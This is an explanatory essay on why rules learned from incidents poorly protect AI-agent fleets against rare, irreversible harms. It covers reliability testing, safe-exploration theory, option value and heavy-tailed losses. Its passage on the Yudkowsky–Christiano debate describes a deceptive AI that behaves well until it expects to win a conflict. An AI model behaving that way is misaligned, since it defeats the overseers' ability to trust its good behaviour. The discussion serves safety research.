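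Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long a conventional test would take. For a program with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour mission, the expected time to the first failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 114 years. One failure is too few for a precise estimate, so a real test would take longer.

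The company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once to speed up testing, but its fleet makes so many calls that testing 82 years' worth in a year would take about 82 times the fleet's capacity. Butler and Finelli also found that testing becomes practical if a program receives inputs rarely and each can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a month, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need only 16 days of testing. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

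Both papers also examine a method in which programmers run software until it fails, repair the fault, and run it again. This closely resembles learning rules from incidents. In the data Littlewood and Strigini report from tests of a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

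They attribute the diminishing returns to the order in which faults appear. A fault that causes frequent failures usually appears early, so programmers remove it early. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so they take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

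Butler and Finelli extrapolated this process for a small experimental program. Removing six bugs cut its failure probability from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. If the improvement continued at the same pace, the program would meet the aircraft standard after programmers removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Rare faults also make the first-loss claim worse than it looks in the invented fleet, where C is a single kind of harm. Suppose instead that C can come about in 100 unrelated ways, each with a rate of 10⁻¹³. The total risk is the same, but a rule learned from the first catastrophe removes only 1% of it, so the company could lose $100 billion and still be almost as exposed as before. A broader rule would remove more of the risk if the 100 ways had something in common.

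Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can increase the failure rate by an unlimited amount, yet most models of the repair process assume that every repair works. The only evidence that a repair has introduced no new fault is a long period without failures afterwards. The same applies to a rule added to a guardrail, particularly a rule that makes an exception to an existing prohibition.

### The curse of rarity

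Programs that learn by adjusting a neural network also face the difficulty that very little of their data shows how to avoid a rare harm. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) describes this problem for self-driving cars. Cars as safe as human drivers would record one fatal accident about every 100 million miles on average, and almost all the rest of their data would be ordinary driving, which contains little information about how to avoid a fatal accident.

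Ordinary data can even make learning harder. In each training step, the program averages over many examples to estimate how to change the network to make it safer. Examples of ordinary driving contribute nothing to this estimate on average, but their individual contributions vary randomly around zero, and this noise can drown out the few critical examples. Liu and Feng compare this average with one that sets the contributions of all ordinary examples to zero. If contributions from ordinary and critical examples are typically the same size, the variance of the full average is at least 1/ρ times as large, where ρ is the share of critical examples. When one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large.

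A system that writes rules from individual incidents avoids this noise because it ignores uneventful calls and can learn from one incident. This is an advantage over retraining a guard model on all the fleet's traffic, but both methods still need an incident to happen first.

Discarding the ordinary data would also help the network, but someone first has to identify the critical examples. Liu and Feng argue that these must include both crashes and near misses, so that the program can learn what worked as well as what failed.

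### When the agent changes

All the calculations so far assume a constant failure rate, but an agent's rate can change whenever the company replaces the model, adds a tool or finds a new kind of customer. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cautions that statistical limits on the risk from AI agents hold only under assumptions about how results carry over to new conditions, and that audits don't test these assumptions.

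Perhaps the company should count models instead of calls. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method whose products have all met their reliability target so far. After *n* successes, an observer who started with no opinion would give the next product a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of meeting its target. If ten successive models have proved safe enough, this gives 11/12 for the eleventh, however many billions of calls the first ten made. The formula is probably too pessimistic for a minor update, which has much in common with the model it replaces, and may be too optimistic for a model with new abilities. Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of similarity between software products that would settle such questions.

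Old incidents lose less of their value than old clean records do. A rule against deleting a database together with its backups remains sensible whichever model runs the agents, because it concerns the database. But a rule that corrects a particular model's habit of misreading a command may be useless, or cause false blocks, once the company has replaced that model. A clean record showing that the previous model never caused C describes only that model and the tasks it received.

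### When the rule works

A successful rule prevents the incidents that would show it is still needed. Suppose the company adopts a rule that stops every case of B. Two years later, its records contain complaints about false blocks but no recent database losses. Without the rule, the agents would have destroyed about 73 databases in that time, but an engineer who looks only at incidents and complaints can't see this and may delete the rule.

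*Trial without Error* (2017) points out that a program that learns by trial and error normally avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, observed that even after learning, such programs tend to return to catastrophic states from time to time. As a program improves, it stops visiting those states, and further training can then erase what it learned about them.

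*Trial without Error* found signs that continued learning made a program playing the video game Pong forget to avoid catastrophic moves. A safeguard blocked every move the researchers had classed as catastrophic, but the program still attempted one about once in every 100 games. The attempts became rarer only when the researchers switched learning off.

As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues propose a separate "fear model" that estimates the probability that a catastrophe is imminent. The main program receives a penalty when that estimate is high. Programs with a fear model solved test problems that ordinary programs failed to solve, and they did better on several Atari games. A written guardrail rule offers similar protection because retraining the agent doesn't erase it. However, a person or program tidying up the rules can still delete it.

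The company can preserve the evidence for its rule against B by recording blocked attempts as well as incidents. It would then see an attempt about every ten days and know that the rule was still needed. It would see an attempt at C only once in 27 years. If the rule against C also stops one harmless call in a million, the record will contain about 100,000 false blocks for every justified one, and anyone who judged the rule by that record would almost certainly remove it.

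### How people judge what they haven't seen

People decide which rules to keep, and their judgement of a rare event depends on how they learned about it. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes decisions from description, such as whether to take a drug after reading a leaflet about its side effects, from decisions from experience, such as whether to back up a hard drive. People who read a description tend to give rare events too much weight, while people who rely on experience tend to act as if rare events mattered less than they do.

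When people choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend at first to accept the certain loss. After fewer than five rounds with feedback, most prefer the gamble, although the average loss is the same for both options.

Researchers disagree about why people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. Fox and Hadar attribute it to sampling error. In a small sample, most people see the rare event less often than its true probability would suggest, so they may be reasoning correctly from unrepresentative data. Barron and Ursino (2013) describe this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, but argue that sampling error doesn't fully explain the underweighting.

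For a harm as rare as C, sampling error alone would make a company's estimate badly wrong. Suppose 1,000 companies each run a fleet like the invented one for 90 days. About nine of them would see C and calculate a rate more than 100 times too high. The other 991 or so would calculate a rate of zero. The average across all 1,000 would be about right, but no single company's estimate would be close, and nearly all of them would underestimate the risk.

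If sampling error is the whole explanation, telling engineers the true rate of C should correct their judgement, but nobody knows that rate. Written scenarios of a catastrophe can make up for missing experience, but engineers may then give the catastrophe too much weight, because people overweight rare events that they know from descriptions.

### Records that only survivors can keep

Some harms also kill the people who would have recorded them. Nobody can find an event in the Earth's past that ended all life, because nobody would be alive to find it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that risk estimates based on the historical record are therefore systematically too low for natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

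In their main example, each period of history has a 50% chance of an eruption, and life has a 10% chance of surviving one. A period can therefore bring no eruption (50%), an eruption that life survives (5%) or one that it doesn't (45%). Survivors can only have lived through the first two outcomes, so on average they find an eruption in 5 of every 55 periods, or 1 in 11. The true rate, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times as high.

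Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this calculation but rejects the conclusion that survivors should raise their estimate. If eruptions occurred in half of all periods, life would be very unlikely to last long. Its survival is therefore evidence that eruptions are rarer, which exactly offsets the distortion.

Suppose, for example, that survivors look back on 11 periods and find one eruption, in a particular period. If the chance of an eruption is *p*, the probability of this history is *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰ × 0.1, where 0.1 is the chance of surviving the eruption. That last factor is the same for every *p*, so it doesn't affect which estimate is best. The history is about 72 times as probable if *p* is 1/11 as if *p* is 1/2, and 1/11 is the best estimate, as it would be for a biased coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses.

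The argument depends on treating one's own survival as ordinary evidence. Thomas defends this by imagining an observer on Mars who studies Earth's history and would exist whatever happened on Earth. The Martian and the human know the same facts about the eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate, although only the Martian could have discovered that life on Earth had ended. Thomas expects some philosophers to disagree, because there are rival views on what people should infer from their own existence. His reply to the original example still seems convincing, since the upward correction leaves out something the survivors know.

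Records of agent failures can also suffer from survivorship bias, a more familiar problem that doesn't depend on this dispute. Thomas compares two ways of studying a diet. If a researcher seeks out people who have reached 100, the fact that none has died of a heart attack shows little about their diet, but if the researcher chose them at random when they were young, the fact that all of them reached 100 shows a great deal. A survey of companies that now use agents resembles the first study, because it omits any company that went bankrupt after an agent destroyed its database. To avoid the bias, researchers would have to list the companies at the start and find out what happened to each one, including those that no longer exist.

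## What changes when the first failure cannot be undone?

A company that goes bankrupt after an agent destroys its database may know exactly which rule it needed, but it no longer has any agents to apply it to. Learning from a mistake helps only if there is still something to protect afterwards. This condition is explicit in learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs improve with experience, where most guarantees hold only for learners that can recover from any mistake.

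Those guarantees concern regret, which is the total reward the best policy would have collected minus the total the learner collected. A policy specifies what to do in each situation. Theorists call a method "no-regret" if its average regret per step approaches zero as the number of steps grows. Such a method may make many mistakes, including ones that lose a lot of reward, as long as they become rare enough.

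Incident-driven rule induction does well by this standard on harm B, the loss of one customer's database in the invented fleet. With a recurrence threshold of five, the average cost is one cent per tool call when the fifth loss occurs and falls to just over a hundredth of a cent after ten years. But the calculation assumes that the fleet is still running after the fifth loss and is worth as much as it was before the first.

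*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes how theorists usually deal with irreversible mistakes. Some return the learner to its starting point at regular intervals. Others assume that it can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. A third approach compares the learner with the best that any policy could achieve from the learner's current state. A learner that has caused an irreversible catastrophe then counts as a success, because no policy could do better from there.

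### Two doors

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once a learner reaches it, makes regret grow at least in proportion to time. For example, a learner might face two unmarked doors that lock behind anyone who goes through. Behind one door it receives a point a day forever, and behind the other it never receives any.

If the doors didn't lock, the learner could open one and come back if it was wrong, losing a point or two in total. With locks, a wrong choice loses 1,000 points over 1,000 days. Suppose the learner picks the left door with probability *p*. Its expected regret is 1,000*p* if the good door is on the right and 1,000(1 − *p*) if it is on the left. At least one of these is always 500 or more. Tossing a coin makes both exactly 500, and no method has a better worst case, because the learner gets no information about the doors before it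 chooses.

If the learner could stay in a corridor and earn half a point a day, it could refuse both doors. It would avoid the trap, but it would earn half a point less each day than a learner that knew the good door, so its regret would still grow without limit. No learner can guarantee both finding the best door and avoiding the trap, because finding the best door requires trying a door that might be the trap.

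Kosoy concludes that avoiding traps takes prior knowledge. For any task that people can already do, somebody has that knowledge, and the hard part is getting it into the program, either as a formal specification or through a person who takes part in the learning. An agent built on a language model starts with much of it. Such an agent can predict that the owner of a live database would object to its deletion without having to try it. Traps are hidden from the agent only when it lacks the relevant knowledge, for example when it is about to restart a service without knowing that a hospital network depends on it.

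### What happens to an agent that tries everything

The problem remains even under a weaker standard in which past mistakes don't count. An asymptotically optimal agent only has to do as well as possible, eventually, from wherever it has ended up, though it must manage this in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. By "incapacitated" they mean that the agent permanently loses any recognisable opportunity to bring about its own destruction. For a capable agent in the real world, that would be a severe loss of ability, since even a pen gives a person such an opportunity.

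The proof begins with an agent that has tried some plan ten times, with poor results, and never intends to try it again. In some possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, an eleventh attempt would bring the highest possible reward forever. An agent guaranteed to do well in every possible world must therefore make the eleventh attempt, and by the same reasoning the twelfth, so it ends up trying every plan infinitely often.

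If one of those plans destroys the agent with a probability of at least *ε* each time it is tried, the agent's chance of surviving *m* attempts is at most (1 − *ε*)^*m*, which shrinks towards zero as *m* grows. If *ε* is one in a thousand, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving a thousand attempts and less than a 0.005% chance of surviving ten thousand.

The proof's one assumption about the real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", is that no course of action leads towards near-maximal rewards forever. An agent that found such a course could stop looking for a better one. The result also covers infinite time and gives no date. A company that replaces its model every 90 days isn't running an asymptotically optimal agent, and agents that carry out users' requests don't try every plan. So the theorem doesn't predict what will happen to the fleet, but it does show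 that "keep experimenting until you are sure of the best method" is an unsafe instruction wherever destruction remains possible.

An agent can avoid this fate by accepting that it may never find the best policy. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the date never comes. At the start, trying the second action once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the first. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1 in 103, and another try has an expected value of less than 0.46. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore stops trying, even though the second action might eventually have doubled its reward permanently.

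### Letting a mentor go first

If an agent can't explore safely, somebody who already knows the dangers can explore instead. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that sometimes hands control to a mentor, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions. They prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

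They tested Mentee in a simulated grid of 100 squares, some with dispensers that often gave a reward of 1 and some with traps that subtracted 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random, without seeking out the dispensers. Mentee let the mentor act for about 7% of its steps. Averaged over 20 runs, it collected more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The proof doesn't guarantee that Mentee is safe overall. Mentee explores only through the mentor, but it could still enter a trap by acting on something it has learned incorrectly.

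*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses that remaining danger with an agent that assigns probabilities to a range of hypotheses about how the world works. The agent takes the most probable hypotheses until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold *β*, then picks the policy with the best worst-case result among them. Suppose it assigns 90% to a world in which a certain deletion is harmless, 8% to one in which the deletion is ruinous, and 2% to all the others. With *β* at 0.85, it considers only the first world and deletes. With *β* at 0.95, it also considers the second and does not delete. It calls on a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than its own cautious plan.

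Their main safety result is that, for any event in a broad class, a designer can set *β* high enough that the agent will probably never be the first to cause it. If the event hasn't happened before, then either the mentor causes it or, very probably, nobody does. The designer doesn't have to describe the event, or even to have thought of it. The agent treats a lack of precedent as a reason for caution, whereas a guardrail that learns from incidents allows an action until it has caused harm.

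The result holds only if the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, and the calculation is far too large to carry out in general. Cohen and Hutter present the method as a formal solution for an agent with unlimited computing power and hope that approximations will keep some of its benefits. The method could also miss a rare harm. In the example, with *β* at 0.95, a ruinous world among the last 2% has no influence on the decision. Protection against very improbable dangers therefore requires a *β* very close to 1, which makes the agent reluctant to do much without its mentor.

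Kosoy obtains a more definite bound by assuming a smaller world, with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. The mentor, here called an advisor, must never enter a trap and must take the best action with at least some small probability. At intervals the agent picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether any hypothesis it still considers implies that the advisor would never take that action. If one does, the agent lets the advisor decide.

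Kosoy's bound on total regret grows as the ¾ power of the agent's planning horizon, and the number of decisions the agent hands over grows roughly as the ¼ power. With a horizon 10,000 times as long, the regret bound would be about 1,000 times as large, and the agent would hand over about ten times as many decisions. The agent still takes one risk, because it discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. If it discards the true hypothesis, it may fall into a trap it once knew was possible.

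### Asking for help in an unfamiliar situation

Real agents rarely meet exactly the same situation twice, so they can't rely on a method that works through a finite list of states. They need a way to apply advice from one situation to another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) call this local generalization in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it should be nearly as safe in a similar one, with an error of at most *L* times the distance between the two, where *L* is a fixed number.

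"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on an ever smaller share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor is certain to avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and sets the right action in each region independently. If there are many more regions than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a slight risk, but the risks accumulate. The agent can avoid this only if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, so that the agent can use an answer from one region to help it choose actions in others.

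With that assumption added, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that combines an ordinary learner with a familiarity test. The learner proposes an action, and the agent looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is close enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor what to do and does that. The learner keeps mistakes rare, and the test limits the harm from each one because the agent acts alone only where the mentor's advice is likely to carry over.

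The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning high rewards in a world with traps. Over *T* steps, with situations described by *n* numbers, its main theorem gives these bounds:

Regret ∈ O(*L* · *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) · (*d* log *T* + 1/*σ*))

Questions ∈ O(*T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) · (*d* + 1/*σ* + E[*D*^*n*]))

The O means "grows no faster than, apart from a constant factor". Here *d* measures how complicated the mentor's behaviour might be, and *σ* measures how widely chance spreads the situations that the agent meets. E[*D*^*n*] is the average of *D*^*n*, where *D* is the greatest distance between any two of those situations. If an adversary chooses the situations freely, the 1/*σ* terms drop out, but the mentor's behaviour must meet a stricter condition. Regret is how far the agent falls short of the mentor, who need not be perfect.

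Both the shortfall in reward (the regret) and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, *T*, so per step they shrink towards zero. This also limits the chance of falling into a trap that the mentor avoids. An agent that falls early into the worst kind of trap loses about one unit of reward on every later step, or about *T* in total, so regret can grow more slowly than *T* only if such a fall becomes less and less likely as *T* grows.

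The agent in this theorem never observes a reward or a loss. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it can become safe without an incident. The first-loss claim therefore doesn't apply to agents that learn this way, even if they start with no knowledge of the dangers.

The number of questions is a serious obstacle. The next table takes the power of *T* alone and ignores all the other factors.

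| Numbers needed to describe a situation (*n*) | Questions in the first million steps | Growth in *T* that cuts the rate of questions tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁴ times |
| 3 | 178,000 | 10⁸ times |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10²² times |
| 100 | 934,000 | 10²⁰² times |

Describing what a coding agent is working on would surely take more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that when *n*, the count of numbers needed to describe a situation, is large, their bounds are barely better than asking for help every time, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that examples collected in advance would help a great deal, because the agent would no longer have to ask questions across the whole range of situations.

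The algorithm also relies on a perfect measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to place them far apart. Commands that restart a service pose the same problem. The command that takes down the hospital network is worded identically to a million harmless ones, so the agent would run it without asking unless its measure reflected what depends on the service. Detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem.

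All these designs also need a safe mentor. In most of them, the mentor chooses the action rather than approving one the agent proposes. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions, simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it. Coding agents that ask permission before a doubtful command rely on the user recognising the danger, which is weaker protection because a developer who would never have typed the command may still click "allow".

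### What waiting is worth

Asking for help takes time, and economists have a way to calculate when the delay is worth it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness. If the owners leave it alone, they can still develop it later, but if they develop it and then learn that it was more valuable as wilderness, they can't restore it. Preserving it therefore has extra value, because the owners can use whatever they learn in the meantime.

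Suppose an agent is about to delete an old database. There is a 90% chance that nobody needs it, in which case deleting it saves storage worth 10. There is a 10% chance that it is the only copy of something important, in which case deleting it causes a permanent loss of 60. The agent could instead ask the owner, who knows whether the database is needed, but the delay would mean a loss of 2.

| Choice | If nobody needs it (0.9) | If somebody does (0.1) | Expected value |
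|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | −60 | 3 |
| Wait, find out, delete only if nobody needs it | 8 | −2 | 7 |
| Wait, find out nothing, delete anyway | 8 | −62 | 1 |

Deleting now has a positive expected value, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test, but waiting for the answer is worth 4 more. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes this net advantage of waiting from the quasi-option value, which is the value of learning given that the agent waits. Here the quasi-option value is 6, the difference between the last two rows. The net advantage is smaller because the delay itself reduces the expected value by 2.

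Waiting for the owner's answer can be better than deleting now even if the answer is unreliable. If the owner notices the danger half the time and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 4, which is still more than deleting now. The two choices are equal when the owner notices the danger one time in three.

The advantage of asking first disappears if the loss is recoverable. If a backup exists and restoring it reduces the payoff by 5, deleting now is worth 8.5, and giving up 2 to ask would be a mistake. This is the strongest argument for learning from incidents when failures are easy to repair, because acting is then the least wasteful way to find out whether an action is harmful, and precautions lose more value than later corrections.

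Waiting is worthwhile only if the agent can learn more before it acts. The OECD's guidance on cost–benefit analysis lists this as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. In the last row of the table, the agent waits and learns nothing, so it would have done better to delete at once. The information has to come from a source other than the deletion itself, such as the owner, a log of who last used the database, or a trial on a copy.

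A system that learns only from incidents has no reason to delay an irreversible action, because waiting gives it no new evidence. It could postpone deleting a database for a year and learn nothing more about the database, since it can learn only from the harm it is trying to avoid.

The company can reduce this problem if it has many similar things at stake. It could let agents delete ten old databases, wait a month for complaints, and only then let them delete the other 990. The owners of the first ten can't get their data back, but the company learns from those deletions before risking the rest. For harm B, this kind of staging gives much of the benefit of waiting. It doesn't work for harm C, the $100 billion failure of a system on which many people depend, because the first failure does most of the damage and there aren't hundreds of similar systems left to protect.

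### The first critical try

In the extreme case, nobody is left to apply the lesson. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He argues that the usual reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it, can't work for these risks. He adds that human instincts and institutions for handling danger developed reactively, through long experience of predators, epidemics, wars and industrial accidents. Those disasters were terrible for the people involved, but they always left survivors and recurred often enough for the survivors to get better at handling them.

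The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its builders intend. In an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he argues that a misaligned system powerful enough to kill everyone would do so, and that its builders must therefore succeed on the "first critical try". He thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed the first time. With unlimited retries, he expects people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

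Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that there will be a first critical try, where failure can't be undone, but argues that researchers can learn useful things before it. They can build small models of alignment failures, test whether they understand what happens inside a system, and work on theoretical questions that they can't yet answer. He accuses Yudkowsky of switching between the claim that there will be a first critical try and the claim that nothing can be learned before it.

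The essay does grant that people can learn a lot from weaker systems that won't kill them if something goes wrong, so the accusation isn't quite fair. Yudkowsky doubts that those lessons will carry over to dangerous systems. Some problems may appear only in systems that are already dangerous, or may return after a first patch seemed to remove them. His main example is a system that behaves well to deceive its builders. If this problem appears about midway through the sequence, about half of the others will appear after it, when good behaviour is no longer evidence that the system is safe.

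Researchers could provoke such problems early and study them in the laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help, but only if they foresee every problem that matters, produce each one in a weaker system, and find solutions that still work in the stronger one.

Christiano is more hopeful on each point. He thinks researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance and, once they have solved it, observe the problems it would have hidden. He also expects abilities to grow gradually and training to continue throughout, so that nobody has to take a method tested on a weak system and apply it to a vastly stronger one.

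The two mainly disagree about a version of the coverage claim, that rules learned from frequent small failures don't cover rare large ones. Neither of them uses local generalization, but it roughly describes their disagreement. It says that the error in applying an old lesson to a new case is at most *L* times the distance between the two. Gradual progress keeps the distance between successive systems small, but the bound is useful only if *L* is small too, meaning that behaviour doesn't change abruptly between similar systems. A deceptive system would violate this condition, because it behaves well as long as it would lose a conflict and stops when it expects to win, and the difference in ability between those two points could be tiny. Christiano's case therefore depends on whether researchers can detect deception in systems still too weak to benefit from it.

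Even if they can, somebody has to act on what they find. Christiano expects that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. He therefore thinks the lack of a second chance makes the scientific problem only somewhat harder, but the institutional problem vastly harder. On his account, the people in charge may well get warnings before the first critical try, and may go ahead anyway.

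## Why can a harm that has never occurred outweigh the frequent ones?

Anyone who decides which warnings to act on has to compare harms that happen every minute with harms that haven't happened yet. The usual measure is expected loss, which is the expected number of incidents in a period multiplied by the loss from each. For the invented fleet, with its ten million tool calls a day, the three harms compare like this:

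| Harm | Expected incidents per day | Loss each time | Expected loss per day | Likely incidents on record after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (an overwritten file) | 1,000 | $10 | $10,000 | about 90,000 |
| B (a destroyed customer database) | 0.1 | $1 million | $100,000 | about 9 |
| C (damage to a system many depend on) | 0.0001 | $100 billion | $10 million | 0 |

Harm C accounts for about 99% of the expected loss. Ranking rules by number of incidents puts the three harms in reverse order of expected loss. Weighting each incident by its cost would correct the order of A and B, which have cost about $900,000 and $9 million after 90 days, but C would still score zero because it has not occurred.

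The figure for C depends on the assumed rate of 10⁻¹¹ per call. By the rule of three, 90 days without C are consistent with any expected loss from zero to $3.3 billion a day. C's expected loss would equal B's at a rate of 10⁻¹³ per call, and A's at 10⁻¹⁴.

### How much loss lies beyond the worst incident so far

A common model for losses that vary widely is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss exceeds *x* is (*x*ₘ/*x*)^α, where *x*ₘ is the smallest possible loss. The exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 1, a loss is one-tenth as likely to exceed 10*x* as to exceed *x*. If α is 3, it is one-thousandth as likely.

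When α is greater than 1, the share of the expected loss that comes from events larger than *u* is (*u*/*x*ₘ)^(1−α). The largest of *n* losses is typically around *x*ₘ*n*^(1/α), the size that one loss in *n* exceeds. Putting this value in place of *u* gives *n*^((1−α)/α), the share of the expected loss that lies beyond the worst incident on record. With a smallest loss of $10 and 1,000 incidents, two values of α give very different results:

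| | α = 1.1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $19 | $13 |
| Mean loss | $110 | $15 |
| Typical largest loss in 1,000 incidents | $5,300 | $100 |
| Share of expected loss beyond it | 53% | 1% |

The median incidents look much alike, so a company that examines ordinary failures would have trouble telling which column describes its own incidents. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* finds an exponent equivalent to about 1.1 for the fortunes of the richest Americans, which implies that the richest 20% hold about 86% of the wealth.

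*What You See and What You Don't See* (Taleb, 2020) derives a more exact formula that accounts for chance in the size of the worst incident. The formula gives 51% for the first column and 0.9% for the second. The paper also shows that the next incident has about a 1 in *n* chance of being the worst yet, whatever the value of α. How much worse it would be depends on the tail. On average, a record-breaking loss is 11 times the old record if α is 1.1, but only 1.5 times if α is 3.

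When the tail is heavy, collecting more incidents helps only slowly. With α at 1.1, 28% of the expected loss would still lie beyond the worst of a million incidents. If α were 3 instead, a company that learned from only a thousand incidents would miss little of the expected loss. The case for worrying about unseen harms therefore depends on how heavy the tail is.

### Measured tails

Many estimates of α for cyber losses are below 1. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, list published estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for eight lines of banks' operational losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found values below 1 for losses between 2008 and 2020, largely regardless of business sector. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) found a somewhat lighter tail, with an α of 1.24,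 in a collection of cyber complaints mostly about fraud. At that value, about 26% of the expected loss would be in losses larger than the worst of 1,000 incidents.

When α is 1 or less, the Pareto distribution has an infinite mean. Any actual set of losses still has a finite average, but that average tends to grow as more incidents are added and can differ enormously from one set to the next, so it is a poor guide to future losses.

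In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that hit at least two organisations. They found more than 150 and measured each by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims they had from each year. This gave an α of 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. They estimate that an event 100 times as large as the largest in their data would happen about once in 206 years and cost around $200 billion.

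That estimate is very rough. When Henderson and colleagues repeated the calculation on resampled data, the standard deviation was 621 years, three times the estimate. The number of victims is also an imperfect proxy for financial losses, and a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits the data about equally well. The researchers don't find the result alarming, since five natural disasters in the past 20 years each cost more than $100 billion and insurers survived them.

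None of these figures comes from AI agents. Their α is unknown because nobody yet has a systematic history of insurance claims for them (*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, 2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that the tail is getting heavier. Incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, as an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year. But the worst cases became more serious. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, alleging that false claims in Google's AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

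A count of incidents per use would show only the improvement. But larger record losses don't prove that the tail has become heavier, because the largest of *n* losses grows with *n* even if the distribution stays the same. With α at 1.1, four times as many incidents would raise the typical record about 3.5 times. The jump from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is far larger than that, but it comes from a few cases that attracted attention. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

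### Why averages and durations mislead

Companies that run software often track the mean time to resolve an incident, partly to see whether their fixes are working. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report on site reliability engineering, Davidovič used simulations to show that such averages are a poor basis for making decisions or spotting trends.

*Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) describes how Davidovič repeatedly split real incidents into two halves, shortened every incident in one half and compared the means. Nash, who created the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a public collection of software failure reports, repeated the experiment with her team on about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. In about a third of the simulations, the mean seemed to increase even though the incidents had been shortened. A few very long incidents dominate the mean, so it is higher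 for whichever half happens to contain them.

If a company judged a new safety rule by the average duration of incidents, it could easily discard a useful rule or keep a useless one. Nash warns that using the median, which extreme values affect less, doesn't solve the problem either.

Duration is also a poor substitute for severity. Across the 7,000 or so incidents, Nash found no statistical correlation between the two, apart from a tiny effect at two companies. One incident lasted 116 hours because the company was updating some logs, and the company wasn't very worried about it. The severity grades came from companies' own status pages, so they don't measure financial losses, but they still give no support for using duration to identify the most serious incidents.

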